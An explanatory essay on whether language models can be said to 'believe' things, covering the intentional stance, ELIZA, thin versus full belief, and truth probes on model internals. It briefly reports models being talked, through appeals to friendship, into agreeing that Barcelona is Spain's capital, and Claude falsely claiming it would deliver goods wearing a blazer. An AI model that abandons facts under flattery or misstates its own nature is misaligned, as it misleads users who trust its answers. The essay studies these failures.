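# Saying that language models "believe": human-like language in public talk and its effects on lay users

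## What it means to speak of a language model as if it had a mind

Researchers, companies and journalists often describe language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with words that people normally use for minds. A typical sentence is "The model believes the answer is Paris", which can be read in at least two ways. A researcher may mean that the model has a thin belief, which is a state in the numbers inside the program that differs between true and false statements, marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true, and affects what the program prints. A lay reader, someone without training in computing or philosophy of mind, may gather that the program has considered the question, holds an opinion and would stand by it, which is closer to the full belief that people ordinarily ascribe to each other.

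"Believe" belongs to what philosophers call intentional vocabulary, words for mental states that are about something, like know, want, intend and lie. ("Intentional" here does not mean "on purpose".) Using such words for a program can be anthropomorphism, which means attributing human mental states, intentions or capacities to something that is not human. People also anthropomorphize things that cannot talk. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, cite a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel in which participants watched simple shapes move and saw pursuit, conflict and fear.

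People are more inclined to attribute a mind to a machine when it uses language. Capraro (2026) suggests in *LLMorphism* that this is because, for most of history, open-ended, meaningful talk came almost only from people, so inferring a mind from fluent speech was a good rule of thumb. Even a mild verb like "says" may contribute. Freire and colleagues point out that in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the grammar puts ChatGPT in the role of a speaker. They don't claim that this causes anthropomorphism, but they think it could strengthen it.

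### What a language model computes

A language model takes in text that has been split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written p(next token | all tokens so far). After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model gives "Paris" a high probability and "Lyon" a low one. A simple selection step then picks a token and adds it to the text. The model repeats the calculation on the longer text, so even a whole essay is produced one token at a time.

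A language model computes probabilities from its input through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer holds a long list of numbers for each token, and the next layer computes new lists from those. These intermediate numbers are the model internals. Programmers don't write them. Developers start with random settings, run the model on an enormous body of text, and keep adjusting the settings to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

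This procedure rewards prediction, and it rewards truth only indirectly, because a model will predict text about France better if its internals carry some information about France. There is evidence that internals do come to carry such information. Freire and colleagues cite work in which Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board in its internals. When they altered that representation, the model's behaviour changed. A researcher who writes that a model "believes" something may have a finding like this in mind. Freire and colleagues caution, though, that being able to decode information from the internals does not show that the model uses it.

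After this training alone, a large language model (LLM) continues text but does not reliably answer questions. It may follow one question with five more. To make a chat assistant, developers train the model further on example dialogues and on people's judgements of which answers are better. Some also reward correct final answers, as *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) describes in the work of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The surrounding software then feeds each conversation to the model as a transcript, usually with instructions that the user does not see, and the model fills in the assistant's lines. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) describes ChatGPT as drawing on both patterns in text and users' preferences. When an assistant prints "I believe it's Paris", the "I" is there because training made such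 lines probable. The pronoun is therefore poor evidence that the model has beliefs, though something inside it may still deserve to be called a belief.

### Description and design

An assistant that prints "I believe" and a newspaper that prints "the model believes" use the same verb, but they raise different questions. The newspaper's sentence is human-like description: wording about a system that attributes human traits to it. The assistant's sentence is part of its human-like design, the features of the system itself, such as saying "I", a name or a voice, that make it seem human. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, draw the same line and study description. They sort it into four kinds:

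- words that make the system a thinker (know, believe, decide)
- words that make it an independent agent (monitor, choose)
- biological metaphors (neurons, synapses)
- words that make it a partner in conversation (users ask it things and it tells them things)

The kinds overlap, since a machine that "decides" is both thinking and acting.

Researchers often write this way themselves. Ibrahim and Cheng ran an automated test on the abstracts of computer science papers, counting an abstract as anthropomorphic if it had at least one sentence in which "he" or "she" would fit the system better than "it". The share of anthropomorphic abstracts among papers on language models rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024.

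*Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) uses Xiao and colleagues' four types of human-like cue: how a system looks, how it writes, what it does, and how far it displays reasoning. According to *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026), polite phrases and expressions of empathy often seem to be deliberate choices by companies, while vivid descriptions of inner experience may be an unintended result of training on human writing. The amount of human-like language also varies with the conversation. Technical questions mostly drew language that set boundaries, while emotional ones drew a good deal of sympathy.

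The distinction between human-like design and human-like description matters because researchers have studied design far more, and an experiment that gives a robot a friendlier voice does not test the effect of a verb in a headline. Inie and colleagues looked for earlier work on anthropomorphism and trust and found studies of robots, voice assistants and websites, but none on how people respond to descriptions of AI products. Their own experiment, with 954 participants, found no overall effect of human-like wording on trust. Ibrahim and Cheng nevertheless cite it among works that associate anthropomorphic perceptions with inappropriate trust. Inie and colleagues discuss that association in their background section, but their data do not support it for wording in general.

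### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will be correct or act well, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Reliance is what people do with the system's output, and researchers usually measure it by checking whether they adopt its answer. Over-reliance means adopting the output when it is wrong.

Suppose a chatbot gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. A student who copies that into an assignment has over-relied on it, even if she would report distrusting chatbots in a questionnaire and copied the answer only because she was in a hurry. Another student may trust the chatbot a great deal and still look the answer up out of habit. If the chatbot had answered "Canberra", copying it would also have been reliance, but sensible reliance. High trust is a problem only where it exceeds what the system's accuracy justifies.

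Many studies measure only the attitude of trust. Inie and colleagues showed people pairs of fictitious products and asked which one they would be more likely to trust as a user, or which would give its users better output. Participants had no actual output to accept or reject, so their answers are evidence about trust, and reliance can only be inferred from them.

### The intentional stance

Using mental words for machines has a well-known philosophical defence. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how someone playing against a chess computer could predict its moves, and distinguished three strategies, which he called stances.

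Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. This works for a branch under heavy snow or an unplugged computer, but a working chess computer has far too many variables. Someone taking the design stance predicts from knowledge of how the thing is supposed to work and assumes that it has no fault. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the example of an alarm clock, since anyone can tell when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But Dennett already thought in 1971 that the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

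That leaves the intentional stance, which means treating the system as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. A chess player, for example, predicts that the computer will not take her knight because it "knows" that it would then lose its rook. Someone who asks a chat assistant for the capital of France predicts the reply in much the same way, by assuming that the assistant has the information and aims to answer. Tracing currents through the chips or following the arithmetic of the layers would not help her.

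In 1971 Dennett made only modest claims for the intentional stance. His definition did not require the computer to really have beliefs, and calling them "belief-analogues" would not change any predictions. Choosing a stance was a practical matter, and the same person could take the intentional stance when playing against the computer and the physical stance when repairing it. He also saw that the strategy fails where the design has a weakness, because it assumes that the design is the best possible. Writing about imaginary aliens, he called the approach "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing", because it carries over only rationality, perception and action from humans, not their hopes and pleasures.

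Freire and colleagues present the stance as a tool with no metaphysical implications, which fits Dennett's 1971 paper better than his 1981 one. By 1981 Dennett was arguing that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively with this strategy is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". A researcher who appeals to Dennett therefore still has to explain how strong a claim they are making with "believes". The stance rests on behaviour, so a researcher who reports a belief in the model's internals is also making a claim about what happens inside it. Newspaper readers see the word without any mention of the stance, and nobody has told them to attribute rationality to the model but not other features of a human mind.

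### ELIZA

In the 1960s, people attributed much more than rationality to a very simple program. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a system at MIT that held typed conversations by rearranging the user's sentences. It scanned each sentence for keywords and applied a rule attached to the most important one. One rule matched "you" followed somewhere later by "me", kept the words in between and put a stock phrase in front, so that "It seems that you hate me" produced "What makes you think I hate you". The rule worked the same way whatever the kept words meant. If the program found no keyword, it printed a remark with no content or returned to something from earlier in the conversation. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried contained about fifty keywords.

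The best-known set of rules for Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, a role he chose with care. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Users similarly attribute to the program knowledge and insight that it lacks.

Weizenbaum reported that some users were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. This worried him because people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output, and ELIZA showed how easily a program could create the illusion that it understood, and so perhaps that its judgement deserved belief. "A certain danger lurks there", he wrote. In the story people usually retell, from his 1976 book and quoted in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, his secretary had watched him build the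 program for months, and after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He came to think that short exposures to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine).

This is weak evidence. Weizenbaum did not say how many users he failed to convince, and he had no comparison group. By his own account, his secretary surely knew that she was typing to a program, so her request for privacy is clearer evidence of emotional involvement than of a false belief. "Delusional" may also be the wrong word. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that the illusion came from the ordinary interpretation people do in every conversation to find meaning, and that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying this process. Weizenbaum sketched experiments but never ran them. One of his questions was what role the initial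 instruction to the user plays. ELIZA worked best when users were first told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist, so even this early case mixes human-like design with human-like description.

Unlike a language model, ELIZA had no store of facts about France, and it discarded nearly everything users typed. Nothing in it could count as even a thin belief about Paris, so users who thought it understood were wrong. With a language model, the thin claim may be true, but a reader can mistake it for the full claim.

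### The alleged harm as a chain

Critics of human-like description say that it does damage. Inie and colleagues collect the warnings, and the first is that such wording produces misplaced trust, which leads in turn to over-reliance, most seriously in areas like medical diagnosis and financial decisions. Another is that people who credit a system with advanced thinking will overestimate it at tasks where nobody has shown that it works. For a word like "believes", the allegation has six steps:

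1. Researchers find a state in the model internals that tracks truth, and call it a belief in the thin sense.
2. The word reaches the public in a press release or a headline, without the definition.
3. Lay readers attribute something closer to a human mind, with sincerity, commitment and perhaps consciousness.
4. They trust the system more than its accuracy warrants.
5. They adopt its answers more often, including wrong ones.
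6. Somebody takes the wrong medicine, loses money or suffers some other damage.

Each link can fail while the others hold. The researchers may have decoded information that the model never uses, in which case even the thin claim is false. A journalist may explain the term or replace it. Readers may take "believes" as a figure of speech, like a driver's remark that the car doesn't want to start. Readers who do attribute a mind to the model may not trust it more, since something that can believe can presumably also lie. People who report more trust may still check answers as they did before. And over-reliance does little harm when the stakes are low, as in a pub quiz.

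For this reason, evidence about one link does not carry over to the next, and effects along the chain can shrink quickly. If half of the people who met the word attributed a mind to the system, half of those trusted it too much, half of those relied on a wrong answer, and half of those came to harm, one reader in sixteen would be harmed. Nor does a person's reliance on a chatbot show that the word influenced them. They may follow its bad advice because its last fifty answers were right, because checking is tedious, or because its manner is warm and confident, and they may never have read a sentence about what the model believes.

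## How a full human belief differs from a thin "belief"

When someone says "Maria believes the last train leaves at eleven", a listener can infer a lot about her. If anyone asked, she would say so and mean it, and she would give the same answer tomorrow or to a differently worded question. She will probably leave the party at half past ten. If she sees a new timetable, she will change her mind, and if her friends miss the train because of her, they can ask her to explain herself. She may also feel sure. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* quotes the philosopher Gilbert Ryle on someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin, and who tells others so without hesitation and agrees when they say it. Ryle thought a belief generally inclines people to do "things of lots of different kinds".

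All of this holds only if nothing interferes. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel gives the example of someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous but keeps quiet in front of a sensitive friend who has just bought a pair. Listeners allow for such exceptions without thinking.

A thin belief guarantees very few of these expectations. Others may still hold for a particular model, but somebody has to check.

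### Which expectations carry over

A thin belief makes a model more likely to print what it "believes", but does not show that the model means it. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, compares Bob, a person, with BOT, a simple question-answering program built on a language model. Alice asks both which country lies south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi. Bob knows that Alice is asking and wants to tell her something she would like to know. BOT has no such intention and does not know that a person will read its answer. Sincerity requires something like Bob's intention, so ascribing a thin belief to a model does not support calling its answer sincere.

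A model's statements about itself can be even further from sincere report. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) describes an exercise in which the AI company Anthropic had a copy of its assistant Claude run a vending machine business in its offices. The copy said it would deliver goods to customers itself, wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie".

Researchers can test whether a model's answers stay steady when a question is reworded, and capable models do well on this. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result. Smolin and Wilder asked 16 different questions about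 each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. Several of the questions were equivalent. For example, a model told to act whenever the risk is above one third should make the same choice if told that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or if offered a bet at two to one.

They then supposed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, stood for the model's degree of belief about each case. When a question asked for a probability, the printed number should scatter around z. When it asked for a yes or no, they used the formula

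log-odds of answering "yes" = a + b × log-odds of z

where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), and a and b are fixed for each question. If b is positive, a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely, and a and b together set the tipping point. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. If the answers had nothing in common, no single number could do this.

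For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve them. This is good evidence that something in the best models stays steady when a question is reworded, at least when the question has a true yes-or-no answer. Because the evidence is behavioural, it doesn't establish what the state inside the model is.

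How consistently a model answers a question depends on the topic. In early 2025 Schwitzgebel asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs and got one answer, then the opposite, then a refusal to choose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked for the element two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, replied that it was iron, listed the elements in order, and concluded that it was cobalt. Both models were much more consistent on common knowledge, such as the capital of France. Newer models may well get cobalt right every time, but a reader still cannot tell from "the model believes P" alone how consistently the model answers questions about P.

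A thin belief supports predictions about action only as far as the system can act. The decisions in Smolin and Wilder's experiment were printed answers and involved no real patients. Schwitzgebel imagines a nursing robot that left a patient's pills in a drawer. If somebody secretly moves the pills, the robot will still go to the drawer when they are due. "It believes the pills are in there" is a natural explanation, and a useful one, because a robot without that belief would have to search for them.

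On a widely held view, which Helton describes in *The Revisability View of Belief*, a state must respond to evidence in some way to be a belief at all. Language models can accept a correction during a conversation, but they may also change their answers when nobody has offered any evidence. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) pressed models to abandon basic facts by appealing to friendship or to general doubts about whether a model can know anything. In some conversations from October 2025, the user got a model to agree that they were friends and that friends trust each other, and the model then accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Some models from February 2026 held out longer, though not always. These conversations show that such failures can happen but don't measure how often. People tend to fail in the opposite way, by inventing excuses to keep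 a belief that matters to them. Knowing that a state tracks truth is not enough to predict whether evidence or flattery will change it.

To answer for a belief, someone has to persist over time. Maria is still around on Monday, remembers what she said and doesn't want to look foolish again. A chat assistant can produce reasons and an apology, but Schwitzgebel found that the models of early 2025 did not reliably keep track of what they had committed themselves to. It is also unclear what would be answering for the belief. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. If he is right, a user who opens a new chat to complain about an earlier answer is talking to a different entity from the one that gave it.

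The last difference is the feeling of conviction, which a thin ascription of belief leaves out by definition. David Hume thought this feeling essential to belief. As Buckwalter, Rose and Turri recount in *Belief through Thick and Thin* (2015), he argued that people can imagine anything they can believe, so believing an idea must differ from imagining it in how the idea feels rather than in its content.

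### People have thin beliefs too

Buckwalter, Rose and Turri were writing about people, not machines, when they distinguished thin belief from thick belief. A person thinly believes a claim if she represents it as true and stores it as information. A thick belief adds something more, such as endorsing the claim emotionally, openly agreeing with it or acting on it.

One example from Buckwalter and colleagues is Stewart, a physics student whose parents taught him at home that the earth is at the centre of the universe. At university he learns the evidence that the earth goes round the sun and gets full marks for explaining it in the exam. Outside class he still believes what his parents taught him. Buckwalter and colleagues feel pulled both ways on whether he believes that the earth goes round the sun, so they say that he believes it thinly but not thickly. They also present evidence that ordinary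 people use both categories.

Thin beliefs are therefore not unique to machines. Stewart has one, but is also a conscious person who can be sincere about other things, who could feel torn, and whom a friend could criticize for holding two incompatible views. A researcher who calls a model's belief thin does not mean to attribute any of this to the model, but a philosopher who knows the older usage might reasonably suppose that the model has the same kind of belief as Stewart.

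### An agent that can go and look

To argue for caution, Shanahan first separates the bare language model from the system that developers build around it. He argues that the bare model is not the sort of thing that has beliefs. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Similarly, a model may "know" that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know. The bare model can still contain knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, without believing it.

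The whole system is a better candidate, since it at least makes sense to ask whether BOT has beliefs. In 2022 Shanahan answered that it did not, because it had no way to find out whether it was right. Bob can look at a map, ask someone who has been there or argue it out with Alice. For Shanahan, only something that can update its beliefs on evidence from the shared world can have beliefs about that world. This condition requires a general ability to check, not that each belief has been checked, so most people who believe this about Burundi can meet it without ever having seen the border.

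In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects some readers' interpretation that he thinks a language model is "just" a word predictor and so could never believe anything. He wishes he had worded some sentences more carefully. He meant to ask when the word "belief" is appropriate, not what belief ultimately is. He writes that the word applies most naturally when a creature finds something out and then behaves differently. For example, a person who is asked whether a pot is full of water can walk over, look in and report back. A program that only exchanges text cannot do this. The need for caution in using the word gradually decreases as developers add abilities, first images, then web searches and running code, then a body in a room or a simulated world.

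Many assistants now search the web and run code, so the objection to BOT applies to them with less force. An assistant that opens a timetable, finds that the last train leaves at half past ten and corrects its answer has done a small version of looking in the pot. How much this weakens Shanahan's argument depends on what the argument rested on. If the problem was that BOT couldn't check anything, engineers have already solved part of it. But the 2022 paper also stressed that Alice is a "language-using animal" who shares a world and an evolutionary history with other people. Web search can't give an assistant that background, and the paper urged just as much caution about a robot that could fetch a sponge. The 2024 note emphasizes finding things out and acting on the result, which is the more persuasive part of the argument because it explains why anyone wants to know what someone believes.

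### Belief without consciousness

Schwitzgebel also ties belief to how an agent tends to act and reason, but he includes its tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as surprise or confidence. On his account, an agent believes something if it has the right pattern of these tendencies, whatever mechanism produces them. A system with no conscious experiences could at best partly qualify as a believer.

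Since nobody can settle whether machines are conscious, he proposes a substitute, "belief*", which drops the requirement of experience. A language model has the belief* that P if, roughly:

- it consistently outputs P, or something equivalent, when someone asks directly
- it often outputs P when P is relevant to another question
- it rarely outputs the denial of P, or text that would read as ignorance of P
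- it commonly draws the obvious conclusions from P together with its other beliefs*
- these tendencies are fairly stable unless new evidence against P turns up

The conditions are deliberately vague, as conditions for a personality trait would be. Schwitzgebel thinks models probably meet them for Paris, but that the models of early 2025 did not meet them for waffles and cobalt. He also expects people to forget the asterisk when they speak. Once robots fetch pills and deliver parcels, saying "the robot believes the pavement is closed" will be so convenient that the meaning of "believe" may change, and asking whether the robot really believes it will sound like a philosopher's quibble.

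In Chalmers's terminology, a system "quasi-believes" P if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes P. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance, but Dennett in 1981 was offering a theory of what belief is, while Chalmers's term leaves that question open. A programmer can ask whether an assistant quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux without settling whether it really believes anything.

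An obvious worry is that quasi-states are too easy to attribute. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that even ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, yet the difference between ELIZA and a modern model does not feel like a matter of degree. The objection is stronger for that desire than for beliefs, since saying that ELIZA quasi-believes Paris is the capital of France would not help anyone predict its replies. Still, the term was never meant to measure how rich a mind is, and it reveals little about that if it applies, at least marginally, to one of ELIZA's states.

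Belief* and quasi-belief both depend on how a model behaves, so finding a truth-tracking state inside it establishes neither until someone checks what the model does across many situations. Consistent behaviour would be enough for belief*, whatever was going on inside the model.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend a way of ascribing beliefs that depends on internal states. Following the philosopher Jerry Fodor, they treat a belief as an internal state that has a content, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and plays the causal role people normally expect of beliefs. They call such a state an "F-belief". This may be an incomplete account of human belief, which can involve self-awareness and emotion, but they argue that an F-belief is genuinely mental and that a language model could have one. They start from the fact that people readily describe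 chatbots in mental terms, and they treat this habit as some evidence of how widely mental concepts apply, though further facts can overturn it.

They do not extend the argument to consciousness. Belief, desire and knowledge have what they call metaphysically undemanding readings, but subjective experience does not, and many theorists think it needs a degree of integration and self-awareness that is hard to attribute to current models. They also defend "belief" only when the speaker makes clear that the word has its undemanding sense. That takes a sentence in a philosophy paper, but headlines usually have no room for it.

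### Belief in degrees

Shevlin, who also co-wrote *Deflating Deflationism*, takes this further in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*. He argues that some mental concepts are deep, meaning that they depend on how the body or brain produces the state. Nausea is deep, so a machine without anything like a gut would not count as nauseous, however convincingly it complained. Other concepts, such as belief, are shallow. If explorers met aliens that had cities and art but no emotions or sensations like ours, the explorers would struggle to describe them without some notion of belief. The English verbs "swim" and "fly" differ in the same way, since we say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim.

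Even if belief is shallow, Shevlin thinks it can come in degrees. Human beliefs vary a great deal. A religious conviction can be part of a person's identity, while a belief about where she left her glasses lasts only minutes. Patients with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they don't connect this to their other beliefs, for example by working out who made the switch and why. Some philosophers place such delusions halfway between belief and imagination. Shevlin suggests rating states on several scales, such as how far they respond to evidence, how freely they combine with other beliefs in reasoning, and how much emotion they carry.

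On such scales a language model would differ from both a person and a chess computer. The chess computer's "beliefs" are about one game, while a model's cover almost everything people write about, and the model can combine them to reach new conclusions. But a model loses much of what it picks up in a conversation when the conversation ends, unless the developers have added a memory, and nothing suggests that it suffers when it has to give up a favourite idea.

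Not everyone accepts that belief is shallow. Shevlin mentions one account on which a believer must be made uncomfortable by contrary evidence, a test that language models would presumably fail. He replies that this account may be right about human belief but still miss what humans and machines have in common, just as a biologist who studies only vertebrate eyes will miss how insects see. His reply is fair, but it shows only that a common category is possible. If belief comes in degrees along several scales, saying only that a model believes something leaves out most of what a reader would need to know.

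### Does predicting the next word rule out belief?

A simpler argument would make all these distinctions unnecessary. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that developers train language models from start to finish to predict tokens, so if the models have any beliefs, they are beliefs about which tokens tend to go together. Shanahan's 2022 paper made a similar claim, that the mechanisms inside a bare model, whatever they are, cannot be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. If that were correct, even thin belief would be impossible.

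Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein reply that a training goal does not determine how a system achieves it. Natural selection favored leaving descendants, and it produced creatures with beliefs about water and predators because such beliefs helped them do so. Similarly, a model trained only to predict text may come to track which sentences are true, as the Othello model described earlier came to represent the board. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) also use the Othello case in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* to argue that next-word training does not stop models from representing the world.

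Grzankowski and colleagues add that next-word prediction is a huge collection of tasks rather than a single one. Completing "2 + 2 =" is arithmetic, and completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is logic. They also argue that "it only predicts the next word" could replace "it believes P" only if the two explanations competed and the one about prediction were better. But an account of someone's neurons does not normally compete with an account of her reasons. And "it predicts the next word" fits every possible output equally well, so no one can use it to predict what the model will print. "It believes Burundi is south of Rwanda" at least gives us reason to expect that the model will put Rwanda north of Burundi.

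They concede more to the sceptic when a model reports feelings. The model's training text is full of people describing their experiences, and this plausibly explains the reports completely, without assuming that the model has experiences.

A single mistake does not rule out belief. Language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", but Grzankowski and colleagues explain that a model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. The mistake is then more like one caused by poor eyesight than one caused by poor reasoning. Widespread and unpredictable failure would count against belief, because we could no longer predict anything by ascribing beliefs to the model.

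So the argument from next-word training doesn't prove that models cannot believe, though its failure doesn't show that they do. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that models have internal representations of the world, but they call the evidence inconclusive on whether models also have the stable dispositions to act that belief and desire require. Smolin and Wilder's results strengthen the case for stability in the most capable models, but only within the narrow kind of decision they tested.

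### When an ascription is undue

A health website might report, "The AI believes this mole is harmless." This could be false even in the thin sense of "believes." Perhaps nothing inside the model distinguishes harmless moles from dangerous ones. Or perhaps something does, but it doesn't influence the answer, or it tracks a feature that often accompanies harmless moles but has nothing to do with why they are harmless. In each case, the people who studied the model have made a mistake about it that better research could correct.

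Even if a model has an internal state that tracks the truth fairly well and guides its answer, the statement that it "believes" something can mislead a reader who takes it as she would take "Dr Patel believes this mole is harmless". She may assume that the model has considered what would happen if it were wrong, has decided to reassure her anyway, and would stand by that decision next month. Further tests on the model would not correct her misunderstanding, because the statement is accurate in the sense its author intended and she has understood it in another.

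How badly this misleads her depends on which of the usual expectations about belief she applies to the model. She may well be right to expect the same answer to a reworded question, but if she expects that the model would have spoken up had it felt uneasy about the mole, she is relying on something nobody has claimed to find.

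## What researchers measure when they say a model believes something

Researchers look for thin beliefs in two places, a model's internals and its answers. To study the internals, they usually train a probe, a small separate model that predicts one property, such as whether a sentence is true, from the numbers inside the larger model. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares this to scanning the brain of someone who is considering a claim and working out from the scan alone whether she believes it.

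### How a probe works

To build a probe, a researcher collects sentences known to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Australia", and labels each one 1 for true or 0 for false. She feeds them to the language model one at a time. For each sentence, she records the list of numbers that the model computes for the last token at a chosen layer, because information from the whole sentence can reach that token. This list, called the activation vector h, contains 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta.

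The probe has one weight for each of those numbers, which together form a second list, w, and a single extra number, b. To score a sentence, it multiplies each number in h by its weight, adds up the results (written w·h), adds b, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a large positive total gives a score close to 1. Training adjusts w and b so that true sentences score high and false ones score low. The researcher can then score a new sentence from its activation vector and read the score as a measure of how far the model "holds it true". The probe's only input is the activation vector, and training the probe does not change the language model.

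A probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any labelling of a thousand sentences, even a random one, so researchers test it on sentences it was not trained on. For example, in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on 1,116 sentences about cities and tested them on another 478.

### A toy example

Suppose the activation vector h had only two numbers and training had produced w = (1, −0.5) and b = 0. The model processes "Paris is in France", and h is (2, 1). The total is 1 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is 0.82, so the probe labels the sentence as true.

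For "Paris is not in France", the activation vector is (1.8, 1.2). The total is 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2, which gives a score of 0.77. The probe labels this sentence true as well, so it has not found a belief about where Paris is. It may have found something simpler, such as a sign that "Paris" and "France" often occur together.

The problem could be the probe rather than the model. With w = (5, −5) and b = −4, the same two vectors would score 0.73 and 0.27, which looks much more like a belief. But a line can separate any two different points, so the new weights are evidence of a belief only if they also work on other sentences.

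### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the readings are mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. People attribute beliefs to a system partly to explain its success, and false beliefs would not explain much. The toy probe might score perfectly on a test of sentences like "Paris is in France", but if the test also included each sentence's negation and the probe labelled both as true, it would be right only half the time.

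Coherence means that the scores are consistent with one another. The scores for a sentence and its negation should add up to about 1, but in the toy example they add up to 1.59. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change its score either. A researcher can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the scores for "even" and "odd" should still add up to about 1.

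Uniformity means that the same w and b work for different subjects, such as cities, plants and the sizes of numbers. The toy covers only one subject, so it can't test uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity partly for practical reasons. A model that marked truth differently for each subject would still track truth in some sense, but nobody could read its beliefs on a new subject.

Use means that the state helps determine what the model prints. To test this, researchers change the numbers and let the model continue. Subtracting twice w from the toy vector (2, 1) gives (0, 2), and the probe's score drops from 0.82 to 0.27. That drop follows from the arithmetic alone, so the test is whether the model's output also changes in a way that makes sense. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false"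 and asks what to take out in the rain. If the model now recommends a newspaper over an umbrella, it was probably using that state.

Use is the hardest criterion to check, because nobody has a good overall account of how a model produces its output. True beliefs would help a model whether it aimed to inform people or to deceive them.

### What happened when researchers added "not"

Real probes have failed in the same way as the toy probe. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) reported probes with impressive accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the test sentences included ones like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, about as good as guessing. Training the probes on some other negated sentences didn't prevent this. Herrmann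 and Levinstein explain that true sentences in such a dataset have much in common besides being true. For instance, most Westerners believe them, and anyone can check them online.

Later probes do much better. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that the result depended more on the language model than on the probe. They trained probes on affirmative sentences and tested them on negated versions of the same facts, in models ranging from Llama-2-7B to the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B. According to Poulis and colleagues, these probes worked well with simple logical changes to a sentence but less well with general-knowledge quizzes.

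Results also depend on which layer of the model the probe reads. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on pairs of one true and one false sentence and measured how often the true one scored higher. A result of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the false sentence scored higher in every pair. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes for sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect from layer 4 onward. But on negated sentences, probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0. They ranked "Paris is not in France" above "Paris is not in Australia", which is what a probe would do if it registered which city goes with which country and ignored the "not". Probes from the middle layers no longer made this error.

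This grading is lenient because it checks only the order of the scores. The toy probe would get full marks for its pair, because 0.82 is higher than 0.77, even though it labels both sentences as true.

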